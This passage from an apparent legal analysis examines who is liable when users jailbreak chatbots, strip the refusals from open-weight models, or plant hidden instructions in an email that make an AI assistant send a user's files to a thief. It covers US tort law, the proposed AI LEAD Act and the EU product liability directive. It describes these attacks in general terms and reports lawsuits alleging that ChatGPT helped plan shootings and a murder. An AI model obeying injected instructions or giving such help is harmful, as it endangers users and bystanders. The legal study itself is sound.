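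The label still matters in some cases. A careful developer can lose if its design was worse than a reasonable alternative, because the jury judges the design rather than the effort behind it. The deployer can be liable for selling a defective product even if it could not have discovered the defect. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That rule would help the neighbour, who does not have the developer's test results.

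Product liability treats safety statutes much as negligence law does. Under the *Restatement*, a product that violates a safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses, while compliance is only evidence that the design was adequate. The main exception is where Congress has overridden state claims, as it has for some medical devices. Complying with or violating California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would be weak evidence in case A. Both laws concern catastrophes and neither sets a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks, so a developer could fully follow its published safety framework and still sell a chatbot with a defective filter.

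### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would settle the dispute over whether AI systems are products. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), known as the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal right to sue on any of four grounds and would treat every AI system as a product for those claims.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove, besides causation | Possible example |
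|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system | It left a published jailbreak unfixed |
| Warnings | The developer did not take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings | It did not tell deployers that the model obeys hidden instructions |
| Express warranty | The system did not match a specific promise or factual claim | It advertised protection that did not exist |
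| Defective condition | The system was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse | An amateur could jailbreak it in minutes |

On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". The claimant need not have bought anything from the developer, so the neighbour could sue. The parties could still dispute whether a jailbreak is foreseeable misuse and how far the man's own crime should reduce the developer's liability.

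For claims of careless design, the bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative design unless the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable". It is less clear whether this requirement also applies to the strict liability ground. The provision uses "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase from the strict liability ground, but cites the ground for careless design. If courts applied the requirement to both, the strict liability ground would add little in cases about weak safeguards. Otherwise, developers would face a tougher rule than many states now impose.

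A jury could sometimes infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw, provided the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from other causes. This rule resembles Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction doctrine" and would help the woman in case B most. An assistant that emails private files to a thief has probably malfunctioned, and the thief's message was not the only cause if an assistant without a defect would have ignored it.

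A claimant alleging inadequate warnings would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it with the scientific knowledge of the time. The developer would not have to warn about dangers obvious to an ordinary user, though the bill presumes that no danger is obvious to a child. A system that violated an applicable safety statute would be defective with respect to the risks the statute covers, while compliance would count as evidence against a defect but would not rule one out. Both rules closely follow the *Restatement*.

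A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. That would probably protect the publisher of an open-weight model if a criminal retrained it to remove its refusals. Because of the word "solely", however, a plaintiff could argue that the original model also contributed to the harm, for example because its safeguards were so easy to remove. A deployer that substantially modified a system would be liable as if it were the developer.

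The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived a customer's rights or unreasonably limited liability. This matters to the woman because her claim may otherwise depend on the assistant's terms of service. The bill would cover suits filed after enactment even when the harm happened earlier. Developers would keep their Section 230 and First Amendment defences, because the bill does not amend Section 230 and Congress cannot exempt a statute from the First Amendment.

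In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley asks why parents can sue over a defective toy car but not over AI. The comparison fits a chatbot that harms its own user better than one that a criminal has manipulated. A manipulated chatbot is closer to a lock that opens to a widely known trick, though most people would still blame the burglar first.

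Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* objects that the bill would force companies to spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools, at the expense of America's lead in AI. It also notes that the bill covers a broad range of harms, including emotional distress and some distortions of a person's behaviour. The cost objection is weak for the careless-design ground, which does not require a developer to adopt a precaution that costs more than it is worth. It is stronger for the strict ground, especially if courts do not require proof of an alternative design.

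AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), published before the AI LEAD Act, argues that judges without technical expertise could steer AI development in unintended ways, and that Congress should prevent fifty different state regimes. The Act would resolve neither concern, because it would leave the meaning of "reasonable" to judges and juries and let states keep or pass stronger protections. Congress had not enacted it by early December 2026, and it will lapse if the current Congress ends without passing it.

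## Is the developer still liable when a user or attacker got round the safeguards?

To win, a claimant must prove that the developer was careless or that its model had a defective design, and must also connect that fault to the injury. The developer will say that a criminal caused the injury. American courts first ask whether the fault made any difference to what happened, which is called factual cause. They then ask whether the injury is the kind of harm the defendant should have to pay for, which is called scope of liability or, often among lawyers, proximate cause.

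### Would the injury have happened anyway?

The usual test of factual cause is whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's fault. In case A, where a man jailbroke a chatbot and injured his neighbour, suppose an expert replays the man's conversation against a better filter, which blocks it 80 times out of 100. If there is a 50 percent chance that a refusal would have made the man drop his plan, the chance that the better filter would have prevented the assault is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The neighbour loses, because he must show that prevention was more likely than not. If the chance of the man giving up was 70 percent, the result is 56 percent and the neighbour wins. The replay can't show how determined the man was, so the parties would argue about that.

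The developer could also argue that the man would have used another chatbot. OpenAI has hinted at this argument in the lawsuits over the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on February 10, 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT repeatedly steered her towards safer answers, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would switch to other AI tools. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

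If courts accepted this argument freely, any careless developer could escape liability by pointing to other careless developers. In some similar cases, courts hold a person liable for harm that would have happened anyway. For example, when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the person who set one of them is liable. But this rule applies only if both fires reached the house, and the man in case A never opened the other chatbot. A better reply for the neighbour is that the developer is guessing what the man would have done.

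The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU) show how claimants plead factual cause. Elizabeth Mall, a bystander injured in the shooting, alleges in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on July 14, that without ChatGPT the gunman "would have been unable to carry out" the attack. That will be hard to prove, but Mall may not need to prove it, because she also alleges that ChatGPT told him when the student union was busy. If he chose his time because of that answer, a bystander could argue that he would otherwise have come at another hour and not shot her.

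It is easier to show that a model increased the amount of harm. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she says he could not have produced so many such documents so quickly without ChatGPT.

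### When does someone else's crime excuse the defendant?

A defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm whose risk made its conduct careless. Someone who gives a loaded gun to a child is liable if the child shoots a friend, but not if the child drops the gun on the friend's toe, because a heavy toy could have caused the same injury. A superseding cause is a later act by someone else that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability.

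Courts used to treat most deliberate crimes as superseding causes. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway's tank car leaked gasoline into a street, and a man struck a match. The court held that the railway could be liable if he was only lighting a cigar, but not if he meant to start a fire.

Under the modern rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, however, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent. Otherwise a duty to guard against crime would be worthless, because the crime would always be a defence. A landlord who leaves the front door of a block of flats unlocked cannot avoid liability by arguing that it was a burglar who attacked the tenant.

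In 2003 a federal judge in New York applied this reasoning to a product in the litigation over the September 11 attacks. Claimants alleged that Boeing had made its cockpit doors too easy to break through, and Boeing blamed the terrorists. The judge refused to dismiss the claims because an intruder taking over the cockpit was the very danger that Boeing should have foreseen. He did not decide whether the doors were defective. A filter for violent requests is similar because its purpose is to stop people who want help with violence. If the developer in case A carelessly left the filter weak, the man's assault should not excuse the developer.

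The rule applies only if the crime is of the kind that the missing precaution was meant to prevent. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to test whether its model will write malicious software, and a user jailbreaks the model, sells the software, buys a knife with the money and stabs someone. The developer should not be liable for the stabbing, because the test was meant to prevent harm from malicious software.

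The rule also assumes that the defendant owed the victim a duty. American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime, with exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it has no such duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). This is a good defense to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, unless a court extends *Tarasoff*. It is much weaker against a claim that ChatGPT itself gave dangerous help, because a company must take care over what its own product does.

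### Comparisons with guns

In gun cases, liability depends heavily on the defendant's contact with the criminal. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone who supplies a dangerous thing can be liable for the resulting harm if he knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient is likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a woman to recover from a store that had sold a rifle to her drunken former boyfriend, who shot her with it.

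Courts have usually been reluctant to hold manufacturers liable for crimes committed with their products. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty to market guns more carefully, partly because so many people were involved between a gun's manufacture and the shooting. In 2005 Congress barred most suits against the gun industry over criminal misuse, with an exception for negligent entrustment. AI developers have no comparable statutory protection.

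A developer that runs its own chatbot is in some ways closer to the store clerk than to the factory, because it deals directly with users and can end their access at any time. But the clerk could see that the customer was drunk, whereas the developer in case A has millions of customers and may know nothing about the man until he starts typing. Entrustment is therefore a promising theory only if something in his conversations or account history gave the developer reason to expect violence.

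### Helping a criminal knowingly

Some claimants also accuse developers of aiding and abetting, which requires more than carelessness. In the leading case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies had let the group use their platforms and that their algorithms had recommended its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing, and that offering everyone the same service while failing to remove terrorists did not qualify. In 2025 the Court relied on *Taamneh* to reject Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided the illegal sale of their guns.

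A chatbot's developer also offers its service to everyone, but its model writes an answer for one particular user, which is more active help than hosting his posts. The claimant must show that the company knowingly helped with the wrong, which is harder because a user who jailbreaks a model has defeated the company's attempt not to help. An aiding claim should therefore fail in case A unless someone at the company knew what the man was doing and let him continue. The court in *Taamneh* interpreted a federal terrorism statute, not state negligence law, so the neighbour could lose on aiding and abetting and still pursue a negligence claim.

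### Users who got round safeguards

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their 16-year-old son's suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's November 25 reply denied causing his death and pointed to the suicidal thoughts he had reported having for years before he used ChatGPT. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes the company's argument that, if anything did cause his death, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". According to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*, OpenAI says that ChatGPT referred him to a suicide hotline more than 100 times and that he got round its warnings, for example by saying he was "building a character".

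Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts help OpenAI dispute factual causation, because he might have died anyway. Its misuse defence looks weaker, because in California misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Pretending that a request is for a story is hardly extraordinary, and Krook gives storytelling as a standard example of jailbreaking. The family also alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Raine's messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If so, his pretence did not get past every safeguard. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, but have made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

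The Raine case is now part of a coordinated group of lawsuits in San Francisco, which had grown to 33 by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The court does not appear to have ruled on causation yet.

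In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the shooter got round an account ban by opening a second account. OpenAI had banned the first in June 2025 after she described scenes of gun violence. According to Edelson PC (2026), the Raine family's law firm, the complaints allege that OpenAI's leadership overruled a recommendation to tell the Canadian police, and that the company did nothing when she continued the same conversations on the new account. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The safeguards therefore seem to have worked often, but OpenAI's systems also seem to have had many chances to detect a dangerous user, which supports a claim of negligent entrustment.

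In September OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss these suits. It argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). An unredacted version of its arguments became public on December 7, days after Judge Jacqueline Corley allowed the release of most of the chat excerpts in the court papers. The motions were still pending.

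### Models said to have helped when asked

The FSU claimants do not mainly allege a jailbreak. Mall says that ChatGPT identified weapons in the gunman's uploads, explained how to use them, and discussed how many victims would draw national attention. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two men killed, filed a similar suit in May, arguing that OpenAI "should have realized" where the combination of questions was leading (LegalReader, *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Another survivor sued in August (Sutton, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, 2026).

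OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the FSU suits, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. OpenAI's argument that it could not have known the gunman's plan matters more to a claim that it should have warned someone than to a claim about design. A maker of weak cockpit doors, for example, could be liable for their design without knowing who the hijackers would be. The claimants would still have to show that a careful developer would have blocked these answers, which may be difficult because many people ask innocent questions about guns or about when a building is busy.

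Mall's complaint also quotes OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can become "less reliable in long interactions". If that happened here, OpenAI cannot blame a clever attacker, because the safeguards would have weakened through ordinary use.

Florida's own civil suit over the shooting raises a different problem of proof, because a state that seeks penalties or a court order does not always have to show that the company's fault caused a particular person's injury. The law that the state's attorney general has proposed would fine companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, require them to pay victims, and impose monitors on them (Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). If "taking part" meant only that a chatbot had answered a criminal's questions, a company could have to pay for a crime that would have happened without the chatbot.

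A newer suit concerns a North Carolina woman who allegedly plotted to murder her husband. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports the allegation that ChatGPT fed her delusions about him and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. If she followed such a plan, it would be strong evidence of factual cause. The allegations, if true, would also weaken any argument that her crime was a superseding cause, since the model would have helped shape both her motive and her method.

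### Should a sophisticated jailbreak break the chain?

Holding developers liable for easy jailbreaks but not sophisticated ones would usually give the right result, but a court usually wouldn't need to call the sophisticated jailbreak a superseding cause to reach it. If a jailbreak took experts weeks of original work, reasonable testing would probably have missed it. In that case, either the developer was not careless or its carelessness made no difference.

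A separate causation rule that excused developers whenever the attacker was skilled would give the wrong result when a safeguard is meant to stop skilled attackers. A developer whose model could help make biological weapons has to expect trained biologists and patient hackers. If it carelessly prepared only for amateurs, an expert attack is the risk it ignored, and the attacker's skill should not excuse it.

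A sophisticated jailbreak can also become easy. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours finding one in January and posts it online in March, and the man in case A copies it in May. He needed two minutes, and the developer had two months to respond. The court should therefore judge how hard the attack was for this user on the day he used it, and what the developer knew by then. Several kinds of evidence would help:

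- the conversation log, which shows how long the user took and how many refusals he met
- the date when the jailbreak became public or someone reported it to the developer
- an experiment in which ordinary people, given the same public information, try to repeat it within an hour
- the time or money an expert needs to find an equivalent jailbreak from scratch

FAR.AI's cost estimates show that experts can measure the last of these. A user who asks 200 times in plain words is persistent but shows no technical skill, and the developer has 200 chances to notice the attempts.

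In case A, the neighbour has a fairly good argument on scope of liability if the man used a simple or well-known jailbreak. The neighbour will find it harder to show that a better filter would have stopped the assault.

Liability is easier to establish in Case B, where a thief hid instructions in an email and a woman's AI assistant sent him her files. The assistant would not have sent them without the weakness. The theft is not a superseding cause, because theft is one of the main reasons to protect an assistant against hidden instructions. The developer's best defences are that no reasonable precaution would have stopped this message, or that negligence law does not cover the loss of copied files.

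### Who pays how much?

When several parties are at fault, juries usually assign each a percentage of the fault. The effect of those percentages depends on the state. Suppose the jury in case A awards the neighbour $80,000 for medical bills and lost wages and another $120,000 for pain, and assigns 70 percent of the fault to the man and 30 percent to the developer.

| Rule | What the neighbour can collect from the developer |
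|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $60,000 |
| California: all of the financial loss, but only its own share for pain | $116,000 |
| No reduction for a crime the defendant should have guarded against | $200,000 |

In 1997 the Florida Supreme Court held that a store accused of failing to secure its car park could not reduce the damages it owed by blaming a gunman. In 2023 the state's legislature told juries to count the criminal's fault in such suits against property owners, but the change does not cover products. The older rule could therefore matter in the FSU suits. A developer that pays more than its share can try to recover the difference from the criminal, who will often have no money.

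A claimant's own fault reduces the damages she receives, and in Florida a negligence claimant who is more than half to blame usually gets nothing. A jury might blame the woman in case B if she had switched off a confirmation step, but it probably wouldn't blame her for letting an email assistant read her email.

How the loss is divided between developer and deployer depends on what each knew and could have changed. If the developer had warned that the model sometimes obeys hidden instructions, and the deployer still let it send files without approval, the deployer should bear more of the loss. The developer should bear more if it hid the weakness. The deployer's carelessness will rarely excuse the developer completely, because connecting a model to an inbox is a foreseeable way to use it. Any agreement between the two companies that one will reimburse the other does not limit the woman's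 claim against either.

### What can terms of use change?

In the Raine case, OpenAI relies on its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and bar minors from using it without a parent's consent. It also cites a limitation of liability, under which users agree not to treat ChatGPT as a "sole source of truth".

Breaking such a rule can be evidence that the user was partly at fault. But the ban on self-harm also shows that OpenAI expected some users to misuse the product this way, which makes it harder to call the misuse unforeseeable. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and California does not let a company use a contract to excuse itself in advance from liability for fraud or gross negligence. In case B, the terms of the woman's contract could still cap or exclude a claim for ordinary carelessness, particularly if she lost only data or money.

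Terms of use do not bind people who never agreed to them. Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself, "never used ChatGPT", according to a complaint quoted by Fortune (2025). The executor of her estate is suing OpenAI in state court, and Soelberg's estate is suing it in federal court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). OpenAI could try to use its terms against his estate, but not against hers. The neighbour in case A is in the same position as Adams. At most, the terms might entitle the developer to reimbursement from the man who attacked the neighbour.

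### When someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model

Krook compares jailbreaking to substantially altering a product after its sale. In a product liability case, the claimant must show that nobody did this. The comparison is weak for an ordinary jailbreak, because the user only types into the chatbot and doesn't change it. It fits much better when someone downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to remove its refusals.

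In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though it had known that the customer used its machines this way. The outcome can differ if a product was designed to work without its safety feature, and some other states hold makers liable for alterations they should have foreseen.

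Courts have also protected the makers of useful materials that criminals turned into weapons. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the makers of fertiliser used in the bomb, because the bombers had transformed it. *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, an article in The Argument, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng making a similar argument about AI models in general. He writes that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that its maker cannot guarantee how people will use it. The article rejects the comparison for finished chatbots, which reflect thousands of design decisions by their developers, but accepts that a developer has a fair point when a user retrains a model to misuse it.

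The claimant's best reply is to argue that the developer was careless to publish the model, rather than that its safeguards were inadequate. If the developer knew that anyone could remove the refusals cheaply, and its tests showed that the model without them gave expert help with biological weapons, then removal and misuse are the risks that made publication careless. Under the modern rule, neither should be a superseding cause. This argument is much weaker for case A, because advice on hurting a neighbour is easy to find and the benefits of an open model to researchers and businesses probably outweigh the small added risk of an assault.

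Factual cause is also harder to prove. The man may have run the model on his own computer, so the developer would have no log of his use. Someone else may have stripped the safeguards and posted the altered copy, and that person would be a more obvious defendant if anyone could identify him. Other open-weight models may already have offered the same help. Since the developer cannot recall the copies, a court would have to focus on what the developer knew when it published the model.

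The developer of an open-weight model does not always have an alteration defence. If the assistant in case B ran on an unmodified copy, the thief exploited the model exactly as its developer released it. If the deployer had retrained the copy and made it more likely to follow hidden instructions, the deployer would have created the weakness and should bear most of the loss.

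## How does the European Union's new product liability law treat manipulated models?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, counts software as a product, so claimants will soon no longer have to argue that it is one. Developers can be liable under the new rules even if they were not careless, but claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of harm the directive covers.

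### When and where the rules apply

Member states had to pass national laws putting the directive into effect by December 9, 2026. The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market after December 8. A model released in November 2026 therefore stays under the 1985 rules, which never made clear whether software counts as a product. A later update can bring the model under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Putting a much more capable model behind an existing chatbot would probably count as a substantial modification, while a routine fix to a filter would not.

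Many EU countries are late in writing the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the German law covers apps and AI systems from December 9. As of December 4, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

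Delay in passing a national law matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country without a new law, claimants must rely on the old one, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. Claimants may also be able to sue the state for the delay.

### Who is liable, and for what kind of product?

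Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers, but information is not. In 2021 the EU's highest court held, under the old directive, that printing a bad health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the tip and left horseradish on her foot for hours. In case A, where a man jailbroke a chatbot and injured his neighbour, the developer would compare the chatbot's advice to that tip. The neighbour would reply, as Megan Garcia did in Florida, that his complaint is about the software's design. He has some support in the new directive's recitals (its explanatory passages), where the EU refers to a legitimate expectation that algorithms will "prevent hazardous product behaviour". No court has decided whether giving dangerous advice is such behaviour.

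The manufacturer is liable, including any company that puts its own name on the product. A deployer that sells an assistant under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer even if another firm trained the model. Chambers' *The EU's approach to AI liability* notes that a deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product without authorisation. The model's developer is liable as the maker of a component if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. The claimant can sue either company for the whole loss. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, which helps because many developers are American or Chinese.

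The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the deployer's product. In case B, where a thief hid instructions in an email and a woman's AI assistant sent him her files, the developer would argue that the deployer should have designed the assistant to ask her first. That argument is weak if the developer knew that deployers would connect the model to inboxes and did not warn them that it follows hidden instructions.

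### Which harms are covered?

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. The new law removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, and member states may not cap what a company owes.

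The directive does not cover pure economic loss (lost money without any injury or damage) or breaches of privacy by themselves. The recitals distinguish a data leak from the destruction of data. The woman in case B therefore probably has no claim under the directive, even though she could easily show that her assistant was defective. If the thief's message had made the assistant delete her family photos, she could claim the cost of restoring them, unless she had a free backup. If it had made the assistant pay him €5,000, she would again have no claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear its agent's losses. This gap is serious because hijackers usually want to steal something rather than destroy it.

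Her better claim is under the EU's data protection regulation, which the directive does not change. After hackers stole taxpayers' data from a Bulgarian agency, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that fear of misuse can itself count as damage, and that the agency had to prove its security was adequate. Such a claim is mainly against whoever is responsible for handling the data, which in case B is more likely to be the deployer than the developer.

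### When is an easily manipulated model defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but courts ask what the public is entitled to expect, not what it has come to expect, so developers cannot lower the standard by getting everyone used to weak safeguards. The claimant also does not have to propose a reasonable alternative design.

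A better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect, so the neighbour could not win just by pointing to the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. A court could still consider them along with other evidence. Warnings do not make a defective product safe.

When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to the recitals, a security vulnerability can make a product defective. Both points favor a victim of prompt injection, because she used the assistant for its intended purpose and an outsider exploited a known kind of weakness.

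Case A is less certain. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the recitals' examples are an inattentive machine operator and children. Another recital links foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A man who wants help with an assault is predictable but is not acting lawfully, so the developer could argue that the law does not require it to make the chatbot safe when he uses it. The neighbour's best answer is that a court must weigh all the circumstances, and that cybersecurity would mean very little if it covered only lawful attackers. But cybersecurity normally protects a product's owner from outsiders, and here the user was the attacker. The neighbour's claim is stronger if the developer advertised its safeguards, because a court must also consider how the developer presented the product.

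### Getting hold of the evidence

Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. *Product Risks Today* (2026), by another law firm, Freshfields, expects this to include source code, training data and test reports. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present complicated material clearly. In countries where claimants could previously obtain few of their opponent's documents, disclosure may be the most useful change for someone like the neighbour, who cannot otherwise see how the developer tested its filter.

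The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but five presumptions make this easier. The company can rebut any of them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | Defect | It withholds the results of its jailbreak tests |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | A high-risk system lacks legally required protection against attack |
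| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect | An assistant deletes its owner's photos because a stranger's email told it to |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | An assistant that obeys hidden instructions loses its owner's data |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | The claimant would have to explain the inner workings of a model |

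The last presumption matters because many European courts demand more certainty than American ones. Suppose there is a 56 percent chance that a better filter would have prevented the assault. That is enough in an American civil case, but well short of what a German judge normally needs to be convinced. With the presumption, the neighbour can win if the court accepts that proof was excessively difficult and that 56 percent makes the causal link "likely", though at 40 percent he would probably still lose.

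This rule does not help a claimant who cannot show that a defect was likely, however complicated the model is, so Freshfields overstates its effect by calling it a "de facto reversal of the burden of proof". Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the threshold of difficulty. It is unclear whether they may do so, because the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

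### Does skipping adversarial testing create a presumption of defect?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing of systemic-risk models. If a developer skipped it, an injured person could try to prove that breach and have the court presume that the chatbot was defective, but would face three obstacles.

One obstacle is that the testing duty concerns a model, while the presumption applies when a "product" does not meet a safety requirement. The AI Act treats a model as part of an AI system, not as a system in itself. This is probably the smallest obstacle, because the directive covers software and components, and a model should count as at least one of these.

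A more serious difficulty is that testing is something a company does rather than a feature of its product. A chatbot might resist attacks well even though nobody tested it, perhaps because its developer reused safeguards from an earlier model. Freshfields therefore separates requirements for the product itself, such as robustness and cybersecurity, from process duties, such as risk management and documentation. It puts parts of Article 55 in each group and doubts that breaching a process duty shows a defect. But the Freshfields article later cites failure to maintain a risk management system as an example of a breach that can trigger the presumption, which is hard to reconcile with that doubt.

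Other lawyers read the presumption more broadly. In a separate article, Reed Smith argues that deficient technical documentation for a high-risk system could trigger it, and describes the duties for systemic-risk models as similar. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* likewise refers to breaches of the AI Act's safety obligations in general. The best support for this reading is a recital that applies the presumption to a product that cannot log legally required information about its operation, even though missing logs do not make a product dangerous. But the recital does not go as far as covering a missing test, because the ability to keep logs is a feature of the product and testing is not.

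The narrower view is probably right about testing, but it does not rule out a claim based on Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risks. If a developer releases a model with a known universal jailbreak, the weakness is in the product itself. A claimant should therefore focus on the missing safeguard rather than on the testing.

The neighbour fails on the last condition whichever view is correct, because the requirement must be meant to protect against the risk of the harm that occurred, and Article 55 is about systemic risks rather than single assaults. The open question matters mainly to victims of much larger harms, such as people poisoned with a chemical weapon that a jailbroken model helped make.

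The new ban on AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes fits the presumption much better, because it regulates the system's safeguards and protects individuals. Someone who suffered a medically recognised psychological injury after a stranger used a system to make such images of her could argue that the system should be presumed defective because it breached the ban, though a court would have to accept the ban as a product safety requirement.

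Complying with the AI Act does not by itself protect a developer from liability. Compliance is a defence only if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, which would rarely be true of weak safeguards.

### New attacks, missing updates and free models

A developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot defend itself by showing that its staff missed a published paper. This is stricter than the standard Choi proposes for American negligence law.

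The defence's usefulness depends on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is that some jailbreak exists, the defence will almost always fail, because experts have long known about such weaknesses. If the defect is vulnerability to one entirely new technique, the defence might succeed. But the court would consider the defence only after finding that the public was entitled to expect protection against that technique, and it might well not find that. Countries can also differ on whether they allow the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

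The relevant knowledge also changes while the developer controls the product, and a developer that can supply updates still has control. Once a jailbreak is public, the developer can no longer rely on what people knew at release. It also cannot argue that the defect arose after release if the defect is the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not require developers to supply updates, but a developer that leaves a serious weakness unfixed risks having to pay for the harm. The developer is not liable when the product's owner failed to install an update the developer had supplied, which helps developers of open-weight models whose customers keep using old copies.

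Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for anyone to use and alter would normally be exempt. If a deployer then builds that model into an assistant it sells, the deployer, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. The exemption is less clear for a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services. Supplying something free of charge can still be commercial, and a licence that restricts how people use the model may not count as open-source.

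Someone who removes an open-weight model's refusals would probably count as the manufacturer of the altered copy if they market it, but not if they only use it themselves at home.

### The attacker's share of the blame

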